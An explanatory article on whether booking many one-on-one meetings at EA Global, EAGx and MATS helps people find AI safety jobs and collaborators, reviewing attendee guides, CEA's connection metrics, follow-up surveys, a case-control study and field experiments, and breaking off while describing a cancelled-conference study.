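# One-on-one meetings as a route into AI safety jobs and collaborations

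## What the advice is and how people follow it

A one-on-one, or 1:1, is a scheduled conversation between two people, usually about half an hour long, in which they exchange advice, information or introductions. People who want to work in AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm, often hear that they should book many 1:1s, in the hope that a few will lead to a collaborator, a mentor or a job.

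Much of this advice comes from the effective altruism community, whose members try to find the ways of helping others that do the most good and then act on them. AI safety is one of the problems they work on. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) runs the community's main conference series, EA Global (EAG), for people already acting on these ideas. Local organisers run the EAGx conferences, with CEA's support, for a wider and more regional audience. According to CEA's current conference page, *Connect with others dedicated to doing good better*, both kinds last two or three days, draw several hundred to over a thousand people, and admit attendees by application. A week or two beforehand, attendees get access to Swapcard, an app where they post a profile, browse other people's and request meetings.

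MATS is a fellowship that pairs new AI safety researchers with established mentors. Its fellows do research for 12 weeks in Berkeley or London and can apply for a funded extension of six to twelve months, according to MATS's *Launch your career in AI alignment & security*. 80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that gives career advice, now mainly on work related to advanced AI. Its one-on-one team talks to about 1,500 people a year and introduces some of them to specialists in the fields they are considering.

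CEA gives the advice most directly, in a guide it sends to accepted attendees shortly before each event. The newest public version appears to be the one for San Francisco in July 2022. In it, EA Global (2022) urged some 1,500 attendees to book 1:1s before they arrived, reported that first-timers often wished they had spent more time on them, and rated 1:1s above talks for most people. On its current public page, CEA gives milder advice, telling attendees to list their priorities, contact people in advance and leave time for rest and spontaneous conversation, without specifying a number of meetings. Organisers still teach the practice. For example, EAGx Nordics' *EAGxNewbie* (2026) was an online workshop for first-timers on setting goals, filling in a Swapcard profile and requesting 1:1s. Attendees also share guides with one another. *How to best prepare to EAG* is a list of such guides, and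 one reader forwarded it to everyone at a New Zealand summit in 2025.

MATS does not appear to publish guidance for its fellows on booking 1:1s. Its research managers coach fellows on their projects and professional development, so fellows may well hear the advice in private. They may also hear the opposite. In *MATS 9 retrospective and advice*, Kane (2026) tells new fellows that time on their project is usually worth more than time at networking events.

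### From a goal to a follow-up message

Most of the work comes before the meeting. Attendees first decide what they want from the weekend. Kuhan and AW, two well-connected community members who wrote a guide to 1:1s in 2022, suggest starting with one's biggest uncertainties and whatever is holding one back. They also suggest imagining that a planned meeting turned out to be one of the most valuable of one's life, and asking what the two people must have discussed. The question is ambitious for a half-hour chat, but it forces a specific answer. For example, someone torn between a PhD and an engineering job will notice that they need to meet people who have done each.

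Attendees then choose whom to meet. Experts are the obvious choice, and on disputed questions Kuhan and AW advise hearing both sides, for instance from someone who thinks the risk from advanced AI is very high and someone who thinks it is very low. They also recommend peers, who can keep each other motivated and accountable more easily than a mentor and pupil can. Well-connected people know which organisations have openings and who might fund a project, and can make introductions. The guide's list starts with people the attendee can help, such as those with less experience or a smaller network. Zershaaneh, who collected tips from 80,000 Hours' career advisers, adds that people only one or two steps ahead can often help with the next step and are easier to book.

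The attendee now has to write to strangers, some of whom get more requests than they can accept. Nanda and Jemima (2025), in *Advice for Sending Cold Messages to Busy People at EAG*, address this case. Neel Nanda works on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, and the post draws heavily on his own experience of receiving such messages. The structure it recommends is short:

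- one or two sentences of background;
- one to three pieces of evidence that the sender will do valuable work;
- what the sender wants help with, ideally a specific upcoming choice;
- why this recipient is a good person to ask, unless that is obvious;
- a concrete question.

Every part of this structure helps the recipient judge how much good it would do to help the sender. Nanda is happy to give advice and get nothing back, so a sender doesn't need to offer him anything. But he can't see everyone, and he wants to spend his half-hours where they change the most. In effect, he has to guess how much the sender is likely to achieve and how much this one conversation could add to it. The evidence of potential helps with the first guess. The upcoming choice, the reason for asking him and the concrete question help with the second, because even a brilliant sender gains little from a recipient who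 has nothing to tell them.

In one sample message, an undergraduate who has replicated an interpretability paper links to the write-up and says they want to build on one of Nanda's papers. The student asks whether linear probes or sparse autoencoders, two methods for reading information out of a model's internal activity, are the right tool. Recipients can tell within seconds whether they have anything useful to say.

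A test like this favours people who already have something to show, as Nanda and Jemima acknowledge. They accept evidence other than standard credentials, including personal projects and signs of steady self-teaching, and expect less of people early in their careers. They tell anyone who feels like an impostor to send a message anyway. They also say the advice is only for writing to busy people, and that messages to less established people can be far more relaxed.

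*5-Minute Advice for EA Global* recommends filtering profiles by interest or career stage, pasting the same one-sentence introduction into 20 messages and proposing a time in the first message. This takes about ten minutes, or an hour if the attendee tailors each message to the recipient's profile. The pasted introduction gives an overbooked researcher almost no basis for deciding whether to meet, though it may be enough for a peer with an empty calendar.

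Neither approach includes asking directly for a job. *Strangers calling*, a post about cold messages, advises against writing to someone only to get a referral (a recommendation to an employer). Zershaaneh also warns against asking for a job, even though employers may value referrals. If the person doesn't reply, one follow-up is fine. Kuhan and AW add that silence is weak evidence of disinterest, since people at conferences are busy and miss messages.

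Once someone accepts, the attendee prepares questions. It helps to send them ahead with some context, because the meeting is so short. Reading what the other person has written helps even more. Nanda and Jemima point out that the slot is wasted if the conversation turns into a recommendation to read a blog post. *5-Minute Advice* allows half an hour to ten hours for thinking through topics, including searching online for answers first.

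Kuhan and AW suggest that both people begin the meeting by saying what would make it most useful to them. Perhaps the most practical of their stock questions is to describe one's current plan and ask how the other person would improve it. They also recommend turning vague intentions into dated commitments. For example, "I want to think more about my career" could become finishing a named career guide by next weekend and applying for advising within three days, and the other person can offer to check that it happened. Taking notes is important because it is hard to remember who said what after a dozen of these conversations. Zershaaneh suggests closing by asking who else would be useful to talk to, and the same question works with someone who has just declined a meeting.

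After the meeting, the attendee sends thanks and any promised links, and offers introductions after checking that the third person agrees. *5-Minute Advice for EA Global* also suggests that, before parting, attendees ask themselves whether they would want to talk to this person again in a month or two and, if so, propose it then.

CEA's code of conduct also forbids using the app or scheduled meetings for romantic purposes, misrepresenting one's credentials and recording people without permission. *Avoiding some 1:1 pitfalls at EA Global/x* (Darnell, 2025) covers less serious problems. Darnell, whose job attracts complaints, drew on anecdotes and two years of feedback forms, and stresses that bad 1:1s are a small minority. Darnell asks people to accept or decline requests promptly, because a pending request blocks the sender's slot, and to warn the other person if they will be more than five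 minutes late. Most of the other advice concerns the senior person in the conversation. Attendees complained of a mentor who used her phone while they spoke, and of people who pressed them to change careers. Darnell asks advisers to ask questions before giving advice, to remember that the other person knows far more about their own life, and to criticise the plan rather than the person. Darnell also suggests keeping about a metre apart and not making too much eye contact.

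### How many meetings

*5-Minute Advice* sets a target of 20 one-on-ones per conference and calls them ten times more important than talks. Kuhan and AW recommend 3 to 8 hours of one-on-ones a day for anyone unsure how many to have, though they say the right number varies from person to person. At half an hour each, that makes 6 to 16 meetings a day, or 12 to 32 over two full days.

Some people have far more meetings than is typical. *Numerical Breakdown of 47 1-on-1s as an EAG First-Timer* is an account by someone who attended EAG Boston in 2023 for an AI safety nonprofit. The author felt hesitant about writing to strangers until a CEA presentation and online workshop stressed the value of 1:1s. Various people had told the author that attendees typically have four to ten, that 20 is a great number and that 30 is amazing but very tiring. The author aimed for 30, began writing to people a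 week before the event, spent hours reading profiles and had 28 meetings booked two days before the start. Of the 93 people the author contacted, 68 replied. The author ended up having about 47 conversations and attending two or three talks, then developed a cough and took a full day off to recover, but would do it again. A commenter gently cautioned that the risk of burnout is large and that the strategy may not suit most people.

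Kuhan and AW recommend so many 1:1s because they expect the best to have more than 100 times the impact of the median one. They say that most are okay, some are boring and a few are amazing, so they tell readers to search for outliers and not to mind the mediocre meetings. They base this estimate on their own experience and did not measure it, and it is hard to see how anyone would put a number on the impact of a median chat. But if it is even roughly right, one meeting could supply most of the value of a weekend. For example, if 19 meetings are worth one unit each and the twentieth is worth 100, the twentieth supplies 84% of the total.

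Some invented numbers illustrate the argument for having many meetings. If each meeting independently had a 2% chance of a major result, such as a job or a lasting collaboration, the chance of at least one in *n* meetings would be 1 − 0.98ⁿ. That is about 33% for 20 meetings and about 55% for 40. The second 20 add less than the first 20, but 22 percentage points still looks well worth another ten hours of talking.

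The assumptions have three problems. A sensible attendee writes first to the people most likely to be useful, so the thirtieth choice is a worse match than the third. Doubling the number of meetings also doesn't double the hours available for reading people's work and drafting questions, so preparation suffers. Finally, the outcomes are not independent. The attendee brings the same CV and research idea to every meeting, and if the idea is weak, or no one in the field has money to hire that year, all 40 meetings tend to fail together. The table illustrates each problem with numbers that are also invented.

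| Assumption (all numbers invented) | Chance of a major result, 20 meetings | Chance of a major result, 40 meetings |
|---|---|---|
| Every meeting has a 2% chance, independently | 33% | 55% |
| The second 20 are worse matches, at 1% each | 33% | 45% |
| Booking 40 halves preparation, so all 40 drop to 1% | 33% | 33% |
| Half of attendees have a 4% chance per meeting and half have none, and nobody knows which half they are in | 28% | 40% |

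In the third row, the extra 20 meetings add nothing. Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth, and the answer surely differs between people.

Fatigue has the same effect, though perhaps a smaller one than one would think. Darnell prefers giving advice in ten meetings while a bit tired to giving it in six at one's best, since more people get help. But if the extra meetings sometimes make the adviser far too harsh, six is plausibly better, because a rude 1:1 can be worse than none.

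Whether an attendee should book many meetings or only a few depends largely on whether people can spot the outlier in advance. If they can't, each extra meeting is another chance of finding it, and the case for volume is decent. If reading profiles carefully identifies the promising meetings reasonably well, an attendee does better to choose ten and prepare for them properly. Nanda and Jemima assume that a few well-chosen sentences carry at least some information about which conversations are worth having, though they call the estimate very hard.

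Senior people's time also limits how many people can follow the advice at once. For its online conference in December 2025, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) expected more than 1,500 newcomers and had recruited about 120 mentors, or more than 12 newcomers per mentor. In *EA Connect 2025* (2025), CEA announced 15-minute mentor meetings and limits on who could request 1:1s with whom, and warned that some newcomers might not get a mentor meeting.

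### Pairs or groups

*How to network towards a more fulfilling career*, a chapter in the 2026 edition of the 80,000 Hours career guide, suggests an alternative to one-on-one coffees: a two-hour mixer at home on a weekday evening, where the host can see 10 to 15 people at once. The chapter also recommends getting introductions through people one already knows and doing unprompted five-minute favours, such as recommending a book. It plays down dedicated networking events because people there start with little common ground, the events are often awkward, and those who attend are often not the most useful to meet.

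This conflicts with the conference advice less than it seems to. EA Global selects its attendees and lets them read each other's profiles, so much of the complaint about common ground doesn't apply there. The same chapter recommends EAGx conferences as a way to find a community, which 80,000 Hours considers the most powerful networking technique. Its main example is Tom Billington, who went to an effective altruism conference in 2018, met people who led him to advice and seed funding, and started a charity for farmed fish. The mixer may also be hard for newcomers to host. The instructions begin with getting five good friends to commit, and someone trying to break into AI safety from outside may not have five friends in the field.

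Commenters on the 2022 guide challenged the advice more directly. One found two hours with a group of four much more rewarding than four separate half-hour 1:1s. In a group, nobody has to repeat their background four times, everyone sees how the others relate to one another, and any pair can still follow up later. Another commenter agreed about groups and also praised "accidental" 1:1s, which are conversations of ten to thirty minutes with whoever happens to be at breakfast. These vary more in quality, but some had been among that commenter's most productive meetings, so the commenter deliberately leaves slots empty.

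Kuhan and AW argue that a 1:1, unlike a talk or workshop, gives people feedback on their own questions and plans, and does so quickly because the other person can point out a mistake as soon as it appears. Rough arithmetic supports the first point. If people share the time equally, two hours in a group of four gives each person 30 minutes for their own concerns, though with three others responding. Four half-hour 1:1s give each person an hour, with one person responding at a time. It is probably also easier to admit to a failed interview or a shaky plan in front of one person than in front of three. A later commenter defended the guide on other grounds, arguing that repeating the same facts to each new person is a fault of badly run 1:1s, and that preferring groups still concedes that conversations are the point of the conference. The first critic largely accepted this and explained that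 they had been objecting to the general claim that 1:1s should fill most of an attendee's time.

The best format probably depends on what the attendee needs. Someone with a specific decision to make gets more from a one-on-one, while someone looking for collaborators can learn things from watching four people think together that private chats wouldn't reveal. Heavy booking of 1:1s also makes it harder for other people to join conversations. In the *EA Global and EAGx megathread*, where CEA invited suggestions, one attendee asked for more room for small groups, explaining that conversations between two people rarely grow because anyone who wants to join has to worry about interrupting a booked 1:1. Another wanted a marked area where planned 1:1s weren't allowed. Swapcard now lets attendees request small group meetings as well as 1:1s.

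## What attendees and fellows say they gained

CEA has long judged its conferences by how many connections people make there. It calculates this by multiplying the number of attendees by the average number of new connections they report in a feedback survey. EA Global (2024) defined a connection as someone the attendee would feel comfortable asking for a favour, such as reading over a blog post or joining a project. This can be someone new, or someone the attendee already knew but wouldn't have approached before the event.

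### Counting connections

About 900 people attended the October 2021 London conference in person, and 630 took part online. In-person respondents to the survey reported an average of 10.24 connections each, and online respondents 2.41, which implies roughly 9,200 connections in person and 1,500 online, or 10,700 in total. CEA expected totals like this to be somewhat too high, because more engaged attendees are more likely both to make connections and to fill in the survey. However, it found that the keenest respondents, who answered before it offered free books as a reward, had not reported more connections than the rest. Since 74% of in-person attendees answered, the in-person total is probably close to what all of them would have reported.

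Attendees also reported about 12 one-on-ones each, and those with more meetings had more connections. CEA pointed out that it couldn't tell whether one caused the other. A sociable or well-known person would probably have many of both.

Local conferences used the same measure. EAGxBerkeley, held in Oakland in December 2022 for 550 to 600 people, recorded an average of 8.1 new connections. EAGxCambridge estimated about 4,200 connections at around £53 each, or £43.46 without the core organisers' pay, which other conferences often leave out. Cost per connection helps organisers compare venues, but it gives meeting a future co-founder the same weight as meeting someone who would proofread a blog post.

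CEA also asks how many of the new connections might be "impactful", meaning that they might help the attendee reach useful work sooner, for instance by leading to a job or a collaborator. EAGxCambridge counted about 1,700 of these. For the three EA Global conferences of 2024, which had 2,870 attendees in total, CEA reported about 27,000 connections, 11,500 of them impactful. The share is about 40% in both cases, but these are attendees' forecasts, made around the end of a stimulating weekend. The Cambridge organisers warned that people generally don't know how impactful a given connection is. Their respondents were optimistic, with 14.5% saying they planned to found an effective altruism organisation as a result of the conference.

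At EA Global's Bay Area conferences, Swapcard meetings rose from 5.26 per person in 2023 to 6.73 in 2024, while reported connections fell from 11.5 to 9.05. Both meeting figures are far below the target of 20 that some guides set. The 2024 event had a narrower theme, and its survey figure comes from only 184 of 820 attendees, so the fall in connections doesn't show that extra 1:1s are useless. But even if every Swapcard meeting in 2023 had produced a connection, more than half of the connections would have come from somewhere else. Some presumably came from 1:1s arranged outside Swapcard, and others from meetups, meals and chance conversations. Survey respondents may also have had more meetings than the average attendee, in which case 1:1s could account for a larger share of the connections.

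### Do the connections lead anywhere?

When CEA published its 2021 results, one commenter objected that it was measuring the number of connections rather than whether they led to anything. The commenter suspected that many conference connections were "a bit fake", and offered a simple model in which junior attendees look for opportunities and senior attendees offer them. In this model, doubling the number of juniors produces many more junior–junior connections. It may add few junior–senior ones, or even reduce the number of good ones, if senior people have to talk to more juniors before finding a match.

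At a hypothetical conference where 100 senior people have ten free slots each, 400 juniors would average 2.5 senior meetings each. With 800 juniors, the average would fall to 1.25, even though the conference's total number of connections would rise. Another reader replied that if the extra juniors are just as promising, the senior people's meetings should be just as good, and the newcomers gain something too. That is a fair defence of a larger conference, but it is less reassuring to a job seeker, who can expect half as many meetings with senior people.

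The critic proposed asking a random sample of attendees to contact their reported connections and seeing who responded, or asking a few months later whether anyone had followed up. Another commenter suggested having attendees name their connections and asking a year later how many had proved valuable. A CEA staff member basically agreed, calling the count a decent, measurable proxy. They said CEA was looking for ways to count connections that cause something good to happen and already planned to follow up.

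In February and March 2023, CEA surveyed about 500 people who had attended EAGx conferences or smaller community retreats three to eight months before. They reported roughly as many connections as they had reported at the time. EAGx attendees averaged 7.1 connections, 3.0 of them impactful, and retreat attendees averaged almost the same. So people seem to keep feeling able to ask these connections for a favour, unless they simply repeated their first guess. This answers only part of the objection, because the counts don't show whether people asked for a favour and got something useful. CEA does not appear to have published the test with named connections.

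The CEA employee who ran the survey asked people to describe what they had gained and scored every answer: 50 points for starting a project, 20 for a job, internship or full-time grant, 10 for a change of focus, 5 for meeting a future collaborator and 1 for being inspired to take an opportunity more seriously. The employee then reduced each score according to how likely the attendee thought the outcome would have been without the event. The three highest-scoring answers at each event made up 20% to 55% of its total. This fits the common belief that a few meetings produce most of the value, but the employee acknowledged that a scale from 1 to 50 partly causes that result.

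One of the top stories came from someone who said that without EAGx Singapore they would never have received funding for independent alignment research or had the courage to apply to MATS, which later accepted them. Another attendee's story scored between 1 and 5 because new contacts in AI safety had helped them enter the field and explore research agendas. A third attendee got "very interesting recommendations" about their career plans, but their story scored zero because nothing tangible had come of the advice yet. That is a sensible rule for counting results, but 1:1s mostly provide advice, which may take years to affect a decision.

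CEA also sorted the answers by type of benefit. With similar categories combined, learning, which covered career options, cause areas and interesting sessions, came out ahead of connections, even though the question was explicitly about how connections had been valuable. CEA still leaned towards designing events around connections, since people can learn about careers online but have few other chances to meet. The result doesn't necessarily favour talks over 1:1s, because an attendee who spends half an hour hearing from a researcher about which jobs exist may well report that as learning.

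Answers like these are good evidence of what people value and how they came by it. Someone who got an internship can usually say who told them about it. The answers are much weaker evidence of what would have happened if the person hadn't attended, which nobody can observe. The Singapore attendee might have found the MATS application online. CEA asks people to estimate such probabilities, and one attendee in 2024 estimated a 5% chance that they would otherwise have met a donor who gave about $35,000. Even if that is right, the attendee's organisation might have raised the money from someone else.

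Low response rates are also a problem. CEA now sends follow-up surveys three to four months after each conference, and only 5% to 10% of attendees answer. One 2024 respondent met the research manager of an AI safety fellowship, applied and became a fellow. Another talked to staff at AI safety organisations, applied for several jobs and was eventually offered the role of chief operating officer at a small one. These things clearly happen, but there are too few replies to tell how often. Waiting longer has a drawback too, because people often don't remember their conversations after three to six months, reports OllieBase, a member of CEA's events team, who also worries that more surveys would tire attendees out. OllieBase made the comment in a discussion of *Case control survey of EAGx attendees*, a study with a comparison group.

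### What CEA counts now

Connections have become less prominent in CEA's reporting. CEA (2025) still gave a total of more than 155,000 connections since 2018 for EA Global's tenth anniversary. But EA Global (2025), a review of that June's London conference, led with attendance (1,596), net cost per attendee (about $850) and how likely people were to recommend the event (9.07 out of 10). It also reported that probably more than 10,000 meetings took place. If each involved two people, that is about 12 or 13 per attendee, close to what people reported in 2021.

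CEA now measures its growth mainly by the number of different people who use its programmes. *CEA is growing again* (Li, McCurdy and colleagues, 2026) reports 2,943 at EA Global in 2025, up from 2,294 the year before. It also reports, using LinkedIn, that the number of people who had taken part in a CEA programme in the previous three years and now hold a high-impact job rose from about 2,250 to about 2,700. A job is much closer to what the 2021 critic wanted than feeling able to ask for a favour. But Li and colleagues say they don't claim that CEA caused these career changes, and the figure can't be traced to 1:1s or conferences, since reading the newsletter can also count as taking part.

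Zach and Oscar (2026), CEA's chief executive and chief of staff, write in *Building sustainable momentum* that CEA still needs better monitoring and evaluation. The director it hired in January 2026 to lead that work has called measuring career changes and donations a top priority.

### Where the wider community finds connections

The 2024 EA Survey covers the whole effective altruism community, so unlike CEA's surveys, it also reaches people who skipped the conferences. It asked respondents where they had made an interesting and valuable new personal connection in the past year, and let them choose several answers. EA Global and EAGx together were the most common answer, at 31.6%, just ahead of contacts made through people they already knew.

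| Source of a valuable new connection | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| A personal connection | 34.1% | 30.8% |
| Local groups | 35.7% | 28.2% |
| EA Global | 26.2% | 20.1% |
| EAGx | 24.0% | 19.2% |
| None of the listed options | 19.0% | 30.6% |

Conferences are therefore one of the main places where people make these connections, but someone with a good local group or a few helpful friends may get much of the same benefit without travelling. The fall across all four sources also suggests that respondents were making fewer valuable connections in general in 2024, rather than that conferences were doing unusually badly.

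People who joined the community recently were less likely to name EA Global, but not less likely to name EAGx. This may be because EA Global selects people who are already acting on these ideas, so fewer newcomers attend. That explanation is at least as likely as EA Global getting worse for newcomers. Among highly engaged respondents, 33.9% named EA Global, compared with 1.7% of the rest. But the survey's description of considerable engagement includes attending EA Global as an example, so this difference is weak evidence of what a newcomer would gain from attending.

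### What MATS fellows report

MATS has published less about contacts. Its review of the April to July 2024 extension phase doesn't give a number of new contacts or collaborators. The review covers 36 fellows, of whom 16 answered a survey near the end and 18 answered follow-up questions roughly five months later. Of those 16, at most 30% (four people) mentioned difficulties with networking and finding collaborators. At least 60% worried about whether they had the technical skills and experience for the jobs they wanted, and more 1:1s wouldn't do much about that.

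The review identifies the MATS Slack workspace as one channel that works. Many former fellows valued staying in it because people there share job openings and offers of collaboration. Others had trouble finding collaborators, funding or a research direction after the programme and felt stuck. MATS listed matching people with collaborators among the most promising improvements. Three of the 18 were unemployed five months later. One who had found work said it "probably only happened because of MATS", which could refer to the training, the mentor, the contacts or having MATS on their CV.

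Kane's account of the January to March 2026 programme is more detailed, though it is only one person's experience. He came from a country with at most about ten AI safety researchers, and was surprised by how often it helped to know someone. Talking with other fellows over dinner saved him from two dead ends, because he learned that other people were already pursuing the same ideas. Such information is rarely secret, but it often isn't online. Kane set out to meet every fellow working in Berkeley, and by the third week he had at least chatted briefly with nearly all of them.

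One MATS fellow found events outside the program fun, but they had led to nothing significant for him by the time he wrote. He thinks being a fellow got him more and better one-on-ones at EA Global than he could have had otherwise. If so, doing the fellowship first makes the conference more useful, and a newcomer who has as many meetings as a fellow shouldn't expect the same results.

Kane prefers project work to networking events, and he also advises fellows new to the field not to apply for jobs during the main programme. A strong project earns a good reference from the mentor, which he considers far more valuable to someone without a PhD or well-known publications. Fellows can look for jobs during the extension, when MATS encourages it. He makes an exception for people who are already established and need the reference less.

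A reader who was coming to MATS from outside the Bay Area challenged this, asking why time away from the project mattered so much when an extension would follow, and whether the programme wasn't a great opportunity to make the most of the local community. Data from 2024 partly supports the reader's point. Only 11% of extension fellows worked from the Berkeley office, while the rest were in London or remote, so for many of them the main programme may be the only long stretch near the Bay Area's researchers. Fellows can leave job applications until the extension, but they often have to meet people in Berkeley before then. Kane's experience suggests a compromise, since the conversations that helped him most were with other fellows at dinner and took almost no time away from his project.

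## Studies with comparison groups and experiments

Comparing attendees with non-attendees gives a better idea of what a conference changes than attendees' own guesses do. In *Case-control survey of EAGx attendees finds no behavioural or attitudinal changes*, Fodor and Tidmarsh (2024) made this comparison for EAGxAustralia 2023, a Melbourne conference they helped organise.

### Six months after EAGxAustralia

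CEA asks attendees directly how a weekend affected them. Fodor and Tidmarsh suspected that people who had enjoyed the weekend would overstate its effects, so they asked only about past behaviour and current attitudes. Their 20 numerical measures covered events attended, donations, the number of people respondents could ask for a favour, the importance of effective altruism in their lives, the priority they gave to eight causes, and how recently they had done eight things, such as reading an article on the community's forum or applying for a job.

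Attendees answered in the weeks before the conference in September 2023. Non-attendees, whom the organisers reached mainly through a mailing list and Facebook groups, answered in October and November. Between March and May 2024, 38 of the 65 attendees and 40 of the 69 non-attendees answered again.

Fodor and Tidmarsh then used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group changed:

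effect = (attendees after − attendees before) − (non-attendees after − non-attendees before)

Subtracting the non-attendees' change from the attendees' change removes the effect of anything that affected both groups equally, such as a bad year for the economy. The groups can start at different levels, but the method assumes that without the conference both would have changed by the same amount.

Of the 20 measures, only donations changed significantly, and neither group changed much on the other 19. Attendees gave 43 Australian dollars more than before and non-attendees gave 1,263 less, so the estimated effect of attending is 1,306 dollars. If the conference had no effect, a gap this large would arise by chance about four times in a thousand. Taken literally, the result means that people who miss a conference halve their donations, which Fodor and Tidmarsh don't believe. Some Australians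 donate once a year, shortly before the financial year ends in June. The first survey asked about a six-month period that included June, and the second about one that didn't. When Fodor and Tidmarsh removed the apparent annual donors, the gap shrank to 341 dollars and was no longer significant.

Two of those measures matter most to someone looking for a job or collaborators. One is when respondents had last applied to work at an effective altruism organisation, scored from 0 (never) to 5 (within the past day). Before the conference, attendees averaged 2.41 and non-attendees 0.55, and the conference had no significant effect on the gap. But the date of someone's latest application doesn't show how many they made or whether any succeeded. Someone who got a job through the conference would probably stop applying, so their score would fall even though they had benefited.

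The other is the number of people in the community whom respondents knew well enough to ask for a favour, which is nearly CEA's definition of a connection. Attendees began with an average of 12.9 such people, and non-attendees with 4.9. EAGx attendees typically report about eight new connections, so if they kept all of these and their older ones, their average should have risen by about 60%. Fodor and Tidmarsh say they can rule out effects larger than about 20% for most measures, which here would be 2.6 people, but the limit may well be looser for this measure because the answers vary so much. One non-attendee reported 200 people in the first survey and 100 in the second, and Fodor and Tidmarsh replaced both numbers with the group's average.

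Even so, a lasting gain of eight would probably have been detected. It would have been as large as the initial gap between the groups, which was highly significant (p < 0.001), and changes in the same people's answers usually vary less than differences between people. Perhaps new connections replaced old ones, or respondents gave a rough impression of their circle both times. CEA's follow-up survey, which still found about seven connections per attendee, covered only people they had met at the event. Most plausibly, a typical attendee's circle grows by much less than the connection count implies, though a few of the new contacts could still be very useful.

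### What the study could have missed

The groups differed from the start. Attendees had been to 5.7 community events in the previous six months, against 3.1 for non-attendees, and the authors suspect that more of the attendees were students. One commenter argued that such different groups would probably have changed differently even without the conference, which would break the method's main assumption. An author replied that a large benefit could stay hidden only if attendees would otherwise have become less involved and the conference happened to offset that decline. The author conceded that this was possible, since people may sign up when they are unusually keen and then return to their usual level of interest. Participation was also low, with the final sample including about 14% of attendees and roughly 3% of the non-attendees whom the organisers tried to reach.

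The sample was also small enough that the study could easily have missed a real effect. Another commenter estimated that it had about a 23% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.2 points on the survey's scales. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 200 people in each group. A difference of 0.2 isn't trivial, because it could mean that a fifth of respondents moved up a whole step, for example from having last volunteered a few months ago to having done so within the past month.

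Another objection is that an average can stay flat while individuals change in opposite directions. Suppose a conference makes 20 out of 100 attendees much more involved, while 20 others become much less involved for unrelated reasons. The average doesn't change, but without the conference it would have fallen. The comparison group reveals this effect only if its members lose involvement at the same rate, and people who were never very involved have less to lose. An author replied that if the benefits of a conference faded within months, the six months after it should still have looked better than the six months before. That is a fair reply about short-lived benefits, but benefits that last for years are harder to detect, because anyone who had attended an earlier conference would already have them at the first survey.

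The authors considered asking who was attending for the first time but didn't. Two commenters said their first EAGx had affected them far more than later conferences, and one credited it with a career change. So the average may be of little use to newcomers, who are the main audience for advice about 1:1s.

CEA's events team welcomed the study but didn't expect to change its approach. It said it mainly wants attendees to find new roles, opportunities and collaborators, and that a few cases often produce much of the value. Fodor and Tidmarsh raise the same possibility. If 10% of attendees benefit greatly, a sample of 38 would include about four of them. Suppose none of the four had ever applied for a job in the community before the conference, and all of them applied in the month before the second survey. Each would move from 0 to 3 on the scale, and the average would rise by 12 ÷ 38, or about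 0.3 points, which a study this small could easily miss.

This defence is more convincing for jobs than for connections. CEA acknowledged that it wants attendees to form more connections, and attendees typically report several each, so that benefit shouldn't depend on four people in 38.

### Could organisers randomise attendance?

Fodor and Tidmarsh suggest taking about 60 borderline applicants, admitting half of them at random and paying everyone to answer a survey six months later. Apart from the conference, the two groups would then differ only by chance.

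A molecular biologist who had attended the Australian conference objected that borderline applicants aren't typical, since the most committed people get in automatically. A better experiment would accept 30 people too many and then exclude 30 at random, but that could remove speakers and volunteers. It would also hurt the people excluded, who may feel resentful and withdraw from the community, so their behavior would be a poor guide to what they would have done without the conference. One author agreed that excluding highly qualified people would do too much harm, while another commenter thought a reliable answer would be worth it. The author preferred to compare attendees with people who were accepted but couldn't come. There were too few of these in Australia, but CEA could combine data from several years of conferences.

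Borderline applicants may be the right people to study for a newcomer's purposes, because a newcomer is more likely to resemble them than to resemble an established researcher. The bigger problem is that, with 30 people in each group, the trial would have even less statistical power than the Australian study. Organisers would need to repeat it at six or seven conferences and combine the results.

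Economists have evaluated CeMENT, a mentoring workshop for female assistant professors, with a randomised trial (mentioned in Campos, Leon and McQuillin, *Lost in the Storm*). Randomising admission to a conference would test the whole conference rather than its one-on-ones. Where newcomers greatly outnumber mentors, as at CEA's online conference in 2025, organisers could instead allocate mentor meetings by lottery, without denying anyone a place at the conference, and later compare newcomers who got a meeting with those who didn't.

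### From meeting to collaboration

Experiments in other fields have tested some of the steps between a conversation and a job. The first is talking to a stranger, which people often fail to do at unstructured events. In *Do people mix at mixers?*, Ingram and Morris (2007) used electronic name tags to track who talked to whom at a business networking party. Most guests had said they wanted to meet new people, but they were much more likely to talk to people they already knew.

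This is a point in favour of booking 1:1s, since an appointment gets two strangers talking even when both have friends in the room. It may matter less to newcomers, who have few friends there to talk to instead. The party may still have been useful to its guests. Columbia Business School's summary of the research, *What Really Happens at Mixers?*, describes mixers as very good for turning acquaintances into friends.

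The best evidence that a brief meeting can start a collaboration comes from *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations* (Boudreau, Brady and colleagues, 2017). In this experiment at Harvard Medical School, the researchers randomly assigned 402 participants to rooms of 28 to 43 people. Apart from a few invited experts, the participants wanted to apply for a medical imaging grant. For 45 minutes, half of each room stood beside posters of their ideas while the others walked around, and then they swapped. Applications were due four weeks later. The researchers compared pairs who had shared a room with pairs who had attended on the same night but in different rooms.

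Sharing a room raised a pair's chance of applying together from 0.16% to 0.28%, an increase of 75%. Nineteen same-room pairs applied together, and about 11 would have done so without sharing a room. The eight extra pairs include at most 16 people, or 4% of participants. The estimate is imprecise. Boudreau and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval from 4% to 112%, but their main estimate is significant only at the 10% level, so a 95% interval would normally include zero.

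The effect came mainly from people in the same clinical area. Both people worked in the same area in 11 of the 19 same-room pairs, compared with 9 of the 33 pairs from different rooms. The researchers found no clear effect for people in different areas. Having written a paper together before was associated with an increase about a hundred times larger than the increase from sharing a room. Reviewers scored applications from same-room pairs no differently from the others, and the researchers didn't track later publications.

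This result offers some encouragement to an AI safety researcher who wants a collaborator, and a reason to concentrate on people with closely related interests. But the Harvard participants had a deadline, a chance at $50,000 and a rule that every application needed at least two people. Most already held faculty positions. People who meet in a 1:1 at EA Global usually have no such project to work on together. The increase of 0.12 percentage points per pair is also far below the 2% chance per meeting in the earlier invented example. However, a participant wouldn't have talked to everyone in the room, and a well-chosen 1:1 should do better than a random pairing.

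Campos and colleagues studied a whole conference, the American Political Science Association's 2012 annual meeting in New Orleans. The association cancelled it less than 48 hours before it began because a hurricane was approaching. It had already published the programme, so the researchers knew who would have attended. They compared these people with participants in earlier years and in a similar conference that went ahead. The study included 17,467 academics and used the same difference-in-differences method as Fodor and Tidmarsh.

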